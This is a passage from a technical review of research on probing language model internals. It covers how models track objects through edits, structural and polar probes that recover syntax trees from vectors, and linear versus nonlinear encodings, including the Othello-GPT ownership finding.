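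*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, November 2026) reports a result compatible with theirs on a different task. Liu probed Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence in simple stories where people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, carried those predictions from sentence to sentence, and applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. It scored 98.1%. But it scored 98.5% when Liu replaced the model's vectors with plain input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier events, so the decoder was doing the tracking itself.

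### Removed everywhere

To find out how the model reaches its answer, Tang and colleagues studied each operation separately. They found that the model handles an object put into a box much as it handles one described as being there from the start. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues had described how a model marks characters, objects and states by their order of appearance, then uses those marks to look up the right item. CodeLlama-13B passes on similar order information for objects that an operation adds.

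Sentences that remove an object have a different effect. Adding one such as "Remove the coin from Box 2" raised the scores the model gave most objects in the text as possible next words, but the coin's score rose less, so the coin fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about another box.

Tang and colleagues suspected that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object. They trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it, and the probes could do this from the vectors at both the object's name and the box number. They then erased the information that the probes relied on. Erasing it at the object's name made the model include the removed object in its answer again. Erasing it at the box number did not, even though the probes were more accurate there. The tag that the model uses is therefore attached to the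 object itself rather than to its presence in a particular box, and it suppresses the object for every box.

Removing an object everywhere still gives the right answer in the original boxes task, because each object occurs only once. Kim and Schuster designed the task to rule out shortcuts, but it allowed this one, which researchers found only by analysing the model's internals. Tang and colleagues then wrote three kinds of text, with 300 examples of each, in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

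| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is in Box 3; the text removes a coin from Box 0, where there is none, and asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a coin; the text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the coin from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The instruction in the first row is impossible to carry out, and a person might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3. The second row is unambiguous, but both models often failed on it. Erasing the tag fixed 73% of those failures in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one. When the coin came back, erasing the tag fixed only 24% of the smaller model's failures, probably because the model must also get the order of the two operations right. The larger model almost never failed in that case, so it must do more than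 global removal.

Later models also fail at updates, though in a different way. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked for the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18, though Opus 4.8 ran out of space before finishing in nine others. Both were right in all 40 when the text stated the current situation. In smaller open models, which Guo and colleagues could probe, wrong answers were mostly old values of the right variable. A linear probe on the models' vectors for these wrong answers still gave the current value an average probability of 82% to 85%, so the right value was available even though the models answered with an old one.

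### Stories instead of boxes

The boxes task reads more like a logic puzzle than ordinary prose. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, used short stories in which someone tidying a room puts a postcard in a drawer, notices a letter there, moves the postcard to a box, and so on. The hardest stories had four objects and four locations. Models were tested on where an object is, rather than on what a place contains, as in the boxes task.

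In the *explicit* version, the model names the place. In the *implicit* version, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to two continuations, only one of which has the character pick up the object from where it really is. Chance is 50%. The accuracy of the Pythia models, which have had no instruction training, rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion. The model with 410 million weights had already reached the human level of 79.3% on the same task. Replacing the objects with invented words, or with absurd ones such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

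Scores based on probabilities can mislead. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) found that untrained masked language models score about 42% on another entity-tracking test, far above its nominal chance level, because the scoring favours answers of certain lengths and frequencies. Such a bias doesn't seem to explain the results here, since the smallest Pythia is close to chance and accuracy falls as the stories get more complex.

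The comparison with people is less exact, because the 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text.

A bigger concern is that the stories may require little tracking. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence that places the object also names where it ends up, so a reader could answer from that sentence alone. The boxes task doesn't allow this, because the contents of a box can depend on the opening description and several separate operations.

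### Which findings conflict

Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the same probe and data, and their findings directly contradict the original interpretation of the Alchemy result. The probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model can track a beaker's state through a series of partial changes.

Studies also disagree about when entity tracking appears. Kim and Schuster concluded that models trained mainly on text don't show it without fine-tuning, while Drożdż and Heilbron find it in a model several hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Both conclusions can't be true of entity tracking in general. The measurements are compatible, though, because Kim and Schuster's task requires the full contents of a box, while Drożdż and Heilbron's requires a choice between two places for one object. When the Pythia models had to write the answer, in the explicit version of the stories, they did no better than chance,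 much as small models did on the boxes. Giving the same models both tasks with the same scoring would show how much of the gap comes from the format, but neither study did this.

The results on stories are also consistent with the claim about code, and with the evidence that additional code helps on the boxes task. Pythia's training data included code, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, so their results don't show whether a model trained on text alone would do as well.

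Tang and colleagues' finding conflicts with the idea that a language model keeps an up-to-date representation of the whole scene as it reads, at least for the models and prompts they tested. It doesn't contradict the 2021 finding that T5 and BART hold information about an object at its mentions, because that finding concerned encoders and Tang and colleagues studied decoders. It also doesn't contradict the results on stories, since a model that gathers facts only when asked can still answer correctly. The removal error wouldn't show up in those stories anyway, because their objects only move and never leave the scene.

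## Can a syntax tree be read from a model's vectors?

The probes described so far predict facts about one word, object or box at a time. A syntax tree involves every word of a sentence, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words that could be linked. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a *structural probe*, which searches for a transformation of a model's vectors that puts words close together in space if they are close in the tree.

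### From a tree to distances

In a syntax tree, adjacent words can be several links apart, like "chest" and "are" in the sentence about the rusty keys. A blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows why this matters with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". A model that linked "was" to the adjacent word "store" rather than to "chef" might continue the text as if the store had run out of food.

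A full table of the distances between words, counted in links, determines the tree, because any two words at distance 1 are linked. If the distances between a model's vectors matched the table, the vectors would contain the tree. But the vectors also hold a lot besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning first multiply them by a matrix $B$, which can discard or rescale parts of them. The probe's estimate of the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then the squared distance

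$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2.$$

In the sentence "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so the tree is a chain with "chase" in the middle. Each noun is at distance 1 from the verb, and the nouns are at distance 2 from each other. Suppose the model's vectors have three entries and $B$ drops the last, which might record whether the word is a noun.

| Word | Model's vector | After multiplying by $B$ |
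|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| chase | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cats | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 1) |

In the original vectors, the squared distance is 17 between "dogs" and "chase", 10 between "chase" and "cats", and 3 between "dogs" and "cats", so the two nouns are wrongly the closest pair. Multiplying the vectors by $B$ changes these squared distances to 1, 1 and 2, which match the distances in the tree.

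Without squaring, the last distance would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ instead of 2. Putting the three points on a straight line would fix this for a chain, but not for a word with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the head and 2 away from the other dependents, so every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the head, which three points can't do. Squared distances work if every link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, because the squared lengths then add up along any path by Pythagoras's theorem. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice, but left the reason open.

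### Training the probe and drawing the tree

The probe learns $B$ from sentences that people have already parsed. Training minimises the gap between the true distance $d_T$ and the predicted one, over all pairs of words in all sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T^\ell}(w_i^\ell, w_j^\ell) - \|B(h_i^\ell - h_j^\ell)\|^2 \right|.$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the sentences and $|s^\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. Dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the loss. For "Dogs chase cats", the untransformed vectors would give errors of 16, 9 and 1 for the three pairs. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the loss would be $2 \times 26 / 9 \approx 5.8$, compared with zero using the $B$ of the example.

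Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They can't just link the words at distance 1, because the distances predicted for a new sentence are rarely whole numbers. One way to find the minimum spanning tree is to start from any word and keep adding the unconnected word that is closest to a connected one. Starting from "dogs", this adds "chase" at distance 1, then links "cats" to "chase" (distance 1) rather than to "dogs" (distance 2).

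The resulting tree doesn't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning train a second probe, with its own matrix $B$, so that the squared length $\|Bh_i\|^2$ matches the word's depth, which is its number of links from the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. In the example, "chase" is the root, with depth 0, and both nouns have depth 1.

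### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks, on parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They scored the distance probe by the share of links it placed correctly, ignoring direction. This is called the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS). They also computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 if both give the same order of closeness for all the words. For the depth probe, they reported how often it found the root and the rank correlation between predicted and true depths.

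Their simplest baseline links every word to the next. The other three use ELMo's starting vectors, each of which reflects only the word itself. One uses these vectors unchanged, and another replaces each with a weighted average over the sentence, where the weights halve with each step away from the word. The last passes them through a recurrent layer with random weights.

| Source of the distances or depths | Links correct | Distance correlation | Root correct | Depth correlation |
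|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo, starting vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| ELMo, weighted average | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| ELMo, random layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
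| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The random layer is the most informative comparison because it mixes in context but is untrained. BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher than it on links. The lead on roots is slightly larger, but vectors without context are enough to identify more than half of the roots, presumably because the root is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Manning describe this as evidence that the models embed entire syntax trees. That is true in the sense that the probe predicts the distance between every pair of words, but few of the trees can be free of errors. If errors were independent, a probe that gets 82.5% of links right would recover all 19 links in a 20-word sentence only about 3% of the time.

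The probe needs only a small part of the vectors. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but accuracy did not improve when $B$ kept more than 64 or 128. Hewitt and Manning found it curious that accuracy levelled off at about the same number of dimensions for all three models. One possible reason is that an exact fit needs a separate perpendicular direction for each link in the tree, or 39 for a 40-word sentence, whatever the model.

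The method also works outside English. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, applied it to a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. Across the 11 languages they tested, the probe placed 76.8% of links correctly on average, against 52.9% for a copy of the model whose layers had random weights. When trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh, the probe still averaged 70.4%. It also worked on word orders that were rare in the training languages. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective before the noun found 86% of the French links where the adjective comes after the noun, and 84% where it comes before.

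### The same matrix, trained as a parser

Parsers had existed for decades, but none worked like the structural probe. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked what advantage this new design offered. They kept the probe's matrix and distance function and changed only the training loss, which they took from an ordinary parser.

The parser's loss is the total predicted distance along the correct tree minus the total along the shortest possible tree (the minimum spanning tree). With plain distances between the untransformed vectors for "Dogs chase cats", the correct tree has a length of $\sqrt{17} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.3$. The shortest tree, which links the two nouns, has a length of $\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{10} \approx 4.9$, so the loss is 2.4. The loss falls to zero once the correct tree is the shortest, even if the distances are wrong. The parser only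 has to make linked words "near" and all others "far", whereas the structural probe has to get the distance between every pair right.

On multilingual BERT, the parser predicted more links correctly than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation between predicted and true distances in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues turned each method's predictions into a tree and measured distances along it, the average gap in correlation shrank to 0.0006. They tentatively prefer counting correct links, because that score is better understood and separates the two methods more clearly.

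The comparison shows that the structural probe's score underestimates how many links a single matrix can extract from BERT. It doesn't refute the claim about distances, which the parser wasn't trained to predict. One reviewer objected that the tree is built into a parser's training, so a parser can't show whether the tree was already in the vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into tables of distances.

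### Nearby words, deep clauses and nonsense

In ordinary text, a rule that links neighbouring words gets almost half of the links right, so an average score can hide a probe's heavy reliance on word order. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested for this reliance in BERT-large and two decoders, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on 80,000 artificial ones, where they could vary one feature at a time.

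Adverbs can separate a subject from its verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Inserting three words this way lowered the probe's accuracy on the link between subject and verb by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another noun next to the verb also caused errors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". Since a tree can't contain loops, this extra link displaced a correct one inside the phrase "to the cabinet". The probe made more such errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb was ungrammatical. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT.

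The blog post on the original probe had shown a similar pattern. When several nouns came between the subject and the verb, BERT-large's vectors still put the subject close to its verb, but the tree as a whole was wrong and sometimes attached "the" to a verb.

In ordinary text, the probe also became less accurate as links got further from the root, and ten levels down it did no better than the model's untransformed vectors. They matched the probe too on the innermost clause of sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to "fox" and "protects" being adjacent, which makes the link easy to find without a probe. Word distance mattered more than depth in these sentences. The probe did best on the deepest clause because its subject and verb are closest together.

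On ordinary text, the probe was still far more accurate than the untransformed vectors or a rule based on word distance, so it detects more than proximity. Its bias towards short links may come partly from its training data, in which most links join neighbouring words. The models may also encode distant links less faithfully, or in a form that a linear transformation distorts.

A probe might also exploit meaning. In "Dogs chase cats", for example, it could use the fact that dogs tend to chase things. Maudslay and Cotterell tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) with grammatical but meaningless "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite the result as evidence that probes don't generalise to such sentences and may therefore rely on shallow cues.

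In their own data, though, how unexpected a word was in its context made little difference to the probe's accuracy, so they expected fewer problems with nonsense than with long or deep links. That finding is compatible with a lower score on invented words, because an unexpected word in ordinary text is still usually a familiar one. The model has learned from other texts whether it is a noun or a verb, and may have much less information about an invented word. The lower score could therefore mean that the probe had relied on meaning, or that the model had less information about the words.

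### Adding type and direction

Distances are the same in both directions, so the structural probe's distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". The depth probe can show that the verb is the head of both nouns, but not which noun is the subject. Chi and colleagues found a clue to how a model might encode this. When they subtracted each dependent's transformed vector from its head's, the differences formed clusters that largely matched linguists' categories of relations, such as subject and object, even though the probe was trained without these labels.

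Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a *polar probe* on this idea. It uses one matrix for two purposes, with distance indicating whether two words are linked and direction indicating how. Training adds a second loss to that of the structural probe. For two links with difference vectors $s$ and $s'$, it is

$$\left(\cos(Bs, Bs') - y\right)^2,$$

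where $y$ is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they don't. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Links of one type should therefore point the same way, at right angles to all other types.

In the example, subtracting "dogs" from "chase" gives $(1, 0)$ for the subject relation, and subtracting "cats" from "chase" gives $(0, -1)$ for the object relation. Suppose in a new sentence, "Birds sing", the vector for "birds" minus the vector for "sing" is $(-0.9, 0.2)$ after the transformation. Its cosine is −0.98 with the subject direction and −0.22 with the object direction. The probe predicts the relation whose cosine has the larger absolute value, which here is the subject relation. The negative sign indicates that the head was subtracted from the dependent, so "birds" is the subject of "sing".

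To test the directions, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two of different types, where chance is 50%. The figure was 95% for the polar probe, 80% for untransformed vectors, 74% for the structural probe and 50% for a polar probe trained on a model with random weights. The structural probe unsurprisingly did badly, since its training didn't involve link types. The untransformed vectors probably did well because they group words by part of speech, and a link from a verb to a noun is more likely to mark a subject or object than, for example, an article.

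A stricter score counts a link only if the words, the direction and the type are all correct. The polar probe reached 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. Llama and Mistral may do worse because they process text from left to right, so a subject's vector can't reflect a verb that comes after it. Scored only on which words are linked, the polar probe was no better than the structural probe. In the 2025 tests on artificial sentences, however, its accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's as the distance between subject and verb grew.

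### From syntax to meaning

The same geometry could apply to what a text describes. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of five kinds of structure: variables in order of size, objects on a grid, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. In a typical text, the ball is left of the plane and below the shirt. The probe has to recover which objects are directly related, how far apart the rest are, and what each relation is.

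Texts tend to mention related things close together, so a probe could succeed by measuring how far apart words are. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore shuffled the statements and ended each text with a question that listed all the names, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" They read only the vectors for the names in that list.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.8, around layers 12 to 15. For types of relation, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both were close to zero in a model with random weights. Replacing the wording of the relations lowered the scores a little, and replacing the names lowered them much more, though they stayed well above chance. The scores also fell as the structures grew. For metro maps and for people's interactions, adding two names cut the score for relation types by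 more than half. Moving the model's vectors along the directions the probe had found changed how likely the model was to answer a question correctly.

These results seem to conflict with those from the boxes task, where Tang and colleagues could read little about the other boxes once the text had asked about one of them. But the tasks differ, because the closing question here concerns every name and the facts in the descriptions don't change once stated. Some of the structures also suit the probe unusually well. Objects on a grid already have distances and directions, and for interactions between people the researchers used only structures that fit exactly into a plane. Metro maps can't fit exactly, because the distance along the lines may differ from the straight-line distance, and the probe identified types of relation less well there.

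### Small phrases and whole clauses

A tree that is readable in the middle layers may have formed gradually in the layers below. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces this formation with structural probes at every layer of BERT. For each part of the tree, it computes an *expected layer*, the average layer at which the probe's score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If accuracy rose from 40% at the start to 60% after layer 1 and 80% after layer 2, then stayed there, the expected layer would be $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 20)/40 = 1.5$.

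In BERT, links inside small phrases, such as "a major stir", had lower expected layers than the links joining those phrases to the main verb. In GPT-2, a decoder, the expected layers for both kinds of link were about equal. The order in BERT suggests that it builds trees from the bottom up, but the order might also partly reflect the structural probe's bias toward nearby words, since links to the main verb tend to be longer.

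The study also relates this timing to grammatical errors, on weaker evidence. BERT-base and BERT-large both gave the correct verb form a higher probability in about 98% of 1,000 test sentences, which leaves only 16 and 17 failures. In these failures, the main clause tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The study concludes that the best time for it to form is in between, but with so few cases and opposite patterns in the two models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

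### Newer models and finer distinctions

BERT and GPT-2 are old models. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 decoders from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion weights. They wanted to know whether the vectors reflect distinctions that the probe's training trees leave out. Their test sentences came in sets of three:

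- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three sentences, the pronoun before the last verb is one link away from that verb, so a perfect structural probe would give the same distance for each. But in all 13 models, and at most layers, the distance was larger in the "expect" sentence than in the "see" sentence, and smaller in the "think" sentence than in the "see" sentence. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3. The extra word "to" could explain the increase but not the decrease. The choice of main verb doesn't explain the differences either, because "What did she expect he ate?" also gave a smaller distance than "What did she expect him to eat?"

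Chen and Chin offer one possible explanation for the pattern, based on *phases*, a concept from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. A phase is a part of a sentence that the grammar completes as a unit, after which later steps can't access most of its contents. On their account, "he" and "ate" share a completed clause, which makes their vectors more similar, while a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat". Phase theory doesn't cover vectors, so they have to assume that words in the same phase have more similar vectors, and that sharing a clause outweighs another boundary that separates "he" from "ate".

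A simpler explanation is that "he" and "ate" are closer because a subject and a tensed verb agree grammatically. To test this, Chen and Chin left the sentence unchanged and replaced only the model's vector for the main verb, for example replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". This should move the pronoun and the last verb closer and push "what" and the pronoun apart, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four effects appeared in eight of the 13 models. In the other five, at least one was absent or reversed.

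The experiment is good evidence that the main verb affects how the vectors encode the clause after it. It is weaker evidence for phases, because the tests with adverbs and extra nouns had shown that structural probes also respond to things other than tree distance. Chen and Chin also cite a comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in which the accuracy of structural probes did not predict how well the models told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

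## Is the information encoded linearly?

The structural probe transforms vectors only linearly, so its errors on distant words could mean that the vectors lack the information or that they encode it nonlinearly. Researchers therefore also ask how the information is encoded, especially whether a linear probe can read it.

### What a linear code is

A model encodes a yes-or-no property linearly if some weighted sum of a vector's entries is above a fixed threshold when the answer is yes and below it when the answer is no. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the two groups of vectors. If the property has more than two values, each value has its own weighted sum, and the value with the largest sum is the answer.

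Attention and the small neural network inside each transformer layer both begin by multiplying the incoming vectors by matrices, which computes many weighted sums at once. The next layer can therefore read a linearly encoded property in one step, but would need extra computation before it could use a nonlinearly encoded one. Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives this as a reason to expect linear codes in general.

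Linear probes can also do little computation of their own, because they can only weight and add the values already in the vector. By contrast, Nanda points out that a powerful enough probe could recover the whole input from the vectors and compute the property from scratch.

Researchers usually test whether information is encoded linearly by training a linear probe and an MLP on the same vectors and labels. A simple MLP has the form $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the MLP does much better, researchers usually conclude that the encoding is nonlinear. If the two do about equally well, a linear probe is enough.

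In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) conclude that the language a sentence is written in is encoded almost entirely linearly. Their results fit this conclusion better for five of their six models than for the sixth. They applied linear and MLP probes to the last token of sentences in five languages. For five models, the linear probe's accuracy averaged between 92.9% and 96.2% across layers, and the MLP's average was within half a point of it. (The paper's introduction gives an average of 99.8% for the linear probes, which doesn't match these figures.) For the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe averaged 85.5% and the MLP did 4.5 points better, with a gap of 8.5 points on Chinese.

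### Exclusive-or

Linear probes cannot decode some properties, even when the vector explicitly contains all the relevant information. The standard example is *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a vector has two entries, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table shows two ways to score these combinations, where a positive score means "true".

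| $x$ | $y$ | Exclusive-or | $x + y - 0.5$ | $x + y - 2xy - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | false | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The first score is linear and gets three of the four cases right, or 75%. No linear score can do better. For any score $s = ax + by + c$, the scores of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to $a + b + 2c$, and so do the scores of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. To get all four cases right, the first pair would need a negative total and the second a positive one, but the totals are equal.

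The second score also uses the product $xy$ and gets all four cases right. If the vector had a third entry that held this product, a linear probe could reach 100%. An MLP doesn't need the extra entry, because it can compute something equivalent. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows.

In practice, a linear probe may not even reach 75%. The usual training loss depends on the probe's predicted probabilities rather than its accuracy. On these four points, a linear probe minimizes that loss by setting its weights to zero and giving both answers a probability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

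The same vector can encode some properties linearly and others nonlinearly. For example, a linear probe may decode $x$ and $y$ perfectly but fail to decode their exclusive-or.

### Black and white

This problem came up in research on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

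In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one token, such as "A4", and the model was trained only to predict the next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

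Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether the model tracked the board by training probes to label each square as black, white or empty from the vector of the latest move. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained model. An MLP probe's error rate was as low as 1.7%. The MLP can't have computed the board from the moves alone, because it was still wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in a way that appears to be essentially nonlinear.

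They then edited the representation to see whether the model's moves would follow. To flip a disc on a chosen square, they adjusted the model's vector $h$ in small steps until the MLP probe reported the new board $B'$:

$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{\partial L(g(h), B')}{\partial h}.$$

Here $g$ is the probe, $L$ measures how far its output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The edit changes the vector and keeps the probe's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary probe training. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers would otherwise use unedited information.

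For a new board with $N$ legal moves, they compared the model's top $N$ predictions with those moves and counted the mismatches as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model's moves therefore depend on what the MLP probe had found, which made the case for a nonlinear code look strong.

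### Mine and yours

Nanda saw two possible explanations. The model might really use a nonlinear code, or it might encode simpler facts linearly, which the MLP probe then combined to compute the colour. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying code would be linear, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, expected it to be nonlinear.

The clue came from a single neuron, which responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were the other way round. The neuron seemed to respond to whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than to the disc's colour. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, because swapping all the colours on a board turns black's legal moves into white's.

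Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore kept the same model and changed the labels. On black's turns, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on white's turns they did the reverse. The table gives the highest accuracy across layers.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label for the square and turn | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
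| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The two linear probes give different results because a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player or it is white's turn, but not both. The model encodes ownership linearly, so the direction that represents black on one move represents white on the next, and a linear probe with fixed weights cannot decode the colour on both moves.

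By a rough calculation, this accounts for most of the linear probe's errors. In the original data, about 53% of squares were empty. A linear probe can detect empty squares with almost 99% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score $0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.5 \approx 77\%$. The linear probes on colour scored 75.0% in one study and 79.6% in the other. Nanda suspects that the MLP probe succeeded by reading ownership and whose turn it was, then computing the exclusive-or itself.

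The new labels also made it much easier to edit the board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's weight vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the model's vector at each layer. They measured errors in the same way as before:

| Change to the board | No edit | Stepwise edit with the MLP probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
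| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The success of these edits matters because almost any code can be made to look linear by inventing labels for whatever a weighted sum happens to separate. The labels "mine" and "yours" are better justified, since they follow from the symmetry of the game, and pushing the vector in those directions changes the model's moves as predicted.

However, the model doesn't rely on the full board in every position. From about the middle of the game, the right moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board continues to affect the moves.

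Both Othello results are correct. A linear probe can recover a disc's owner but not its colour, so whether the model encodes the board linearly depends on how one describes the board. Nanda and colleagues give the example of an imagined model of physics in which a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and since gravity depends on squared distance, the second description may be more natural for the model. The structural probe involves a similar choice, because it fits squared distances to the number of links between words.

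### Words and their endings

The Othello model is tiny and was trained on only one game. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and MLP probes on 25 language models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. The probes were trained to predict a word's identity (that "walked" is a form of "walk") and its inflection (that it is in the past tense).

Inflection was encoded linearly throughout. In English, the linear probe's accuracy was about 90% to 100% at every layer, and the MLP followed the same pattern. Accuracy was also above 90% at most layers in the other languages, except Turkish, where it was 80% to 90%.

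The linear probe's accuracy for word identity started at 80% to 100% in English and fell in later layers. The drop was largest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani conclude that the encoding of word identity becomes more nonlinear deeper in the network.

The MLP results don't support this conclusion well. If the later layers had only changed the form of the information, the MLP should have stayed accurate as the linear probe got worse. But the MLP's accuracy also fell, and it was only slightly better than the linear probe at most depths. The simpler reading is that word identity becomes harder for both probes to recover. Li and Subramani also note that the task has far more possible answers than inflection, and that many of the errors involve rare words.

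Another weakness of the comparison is that the MLP passes everything through 64 hidden units, while the linear probe connects all of the vector's entries (768 in the smallest models and 4,096 in some of the largest) directly to the answers. With thousands of possible words, the MLP can't always reproduce the linear probe's predictions. Some information could therefore be encoded nonlinearly even if the gap between the probes is small. Interpreting the gap requires an MLP that can compute everything the linear probe can.

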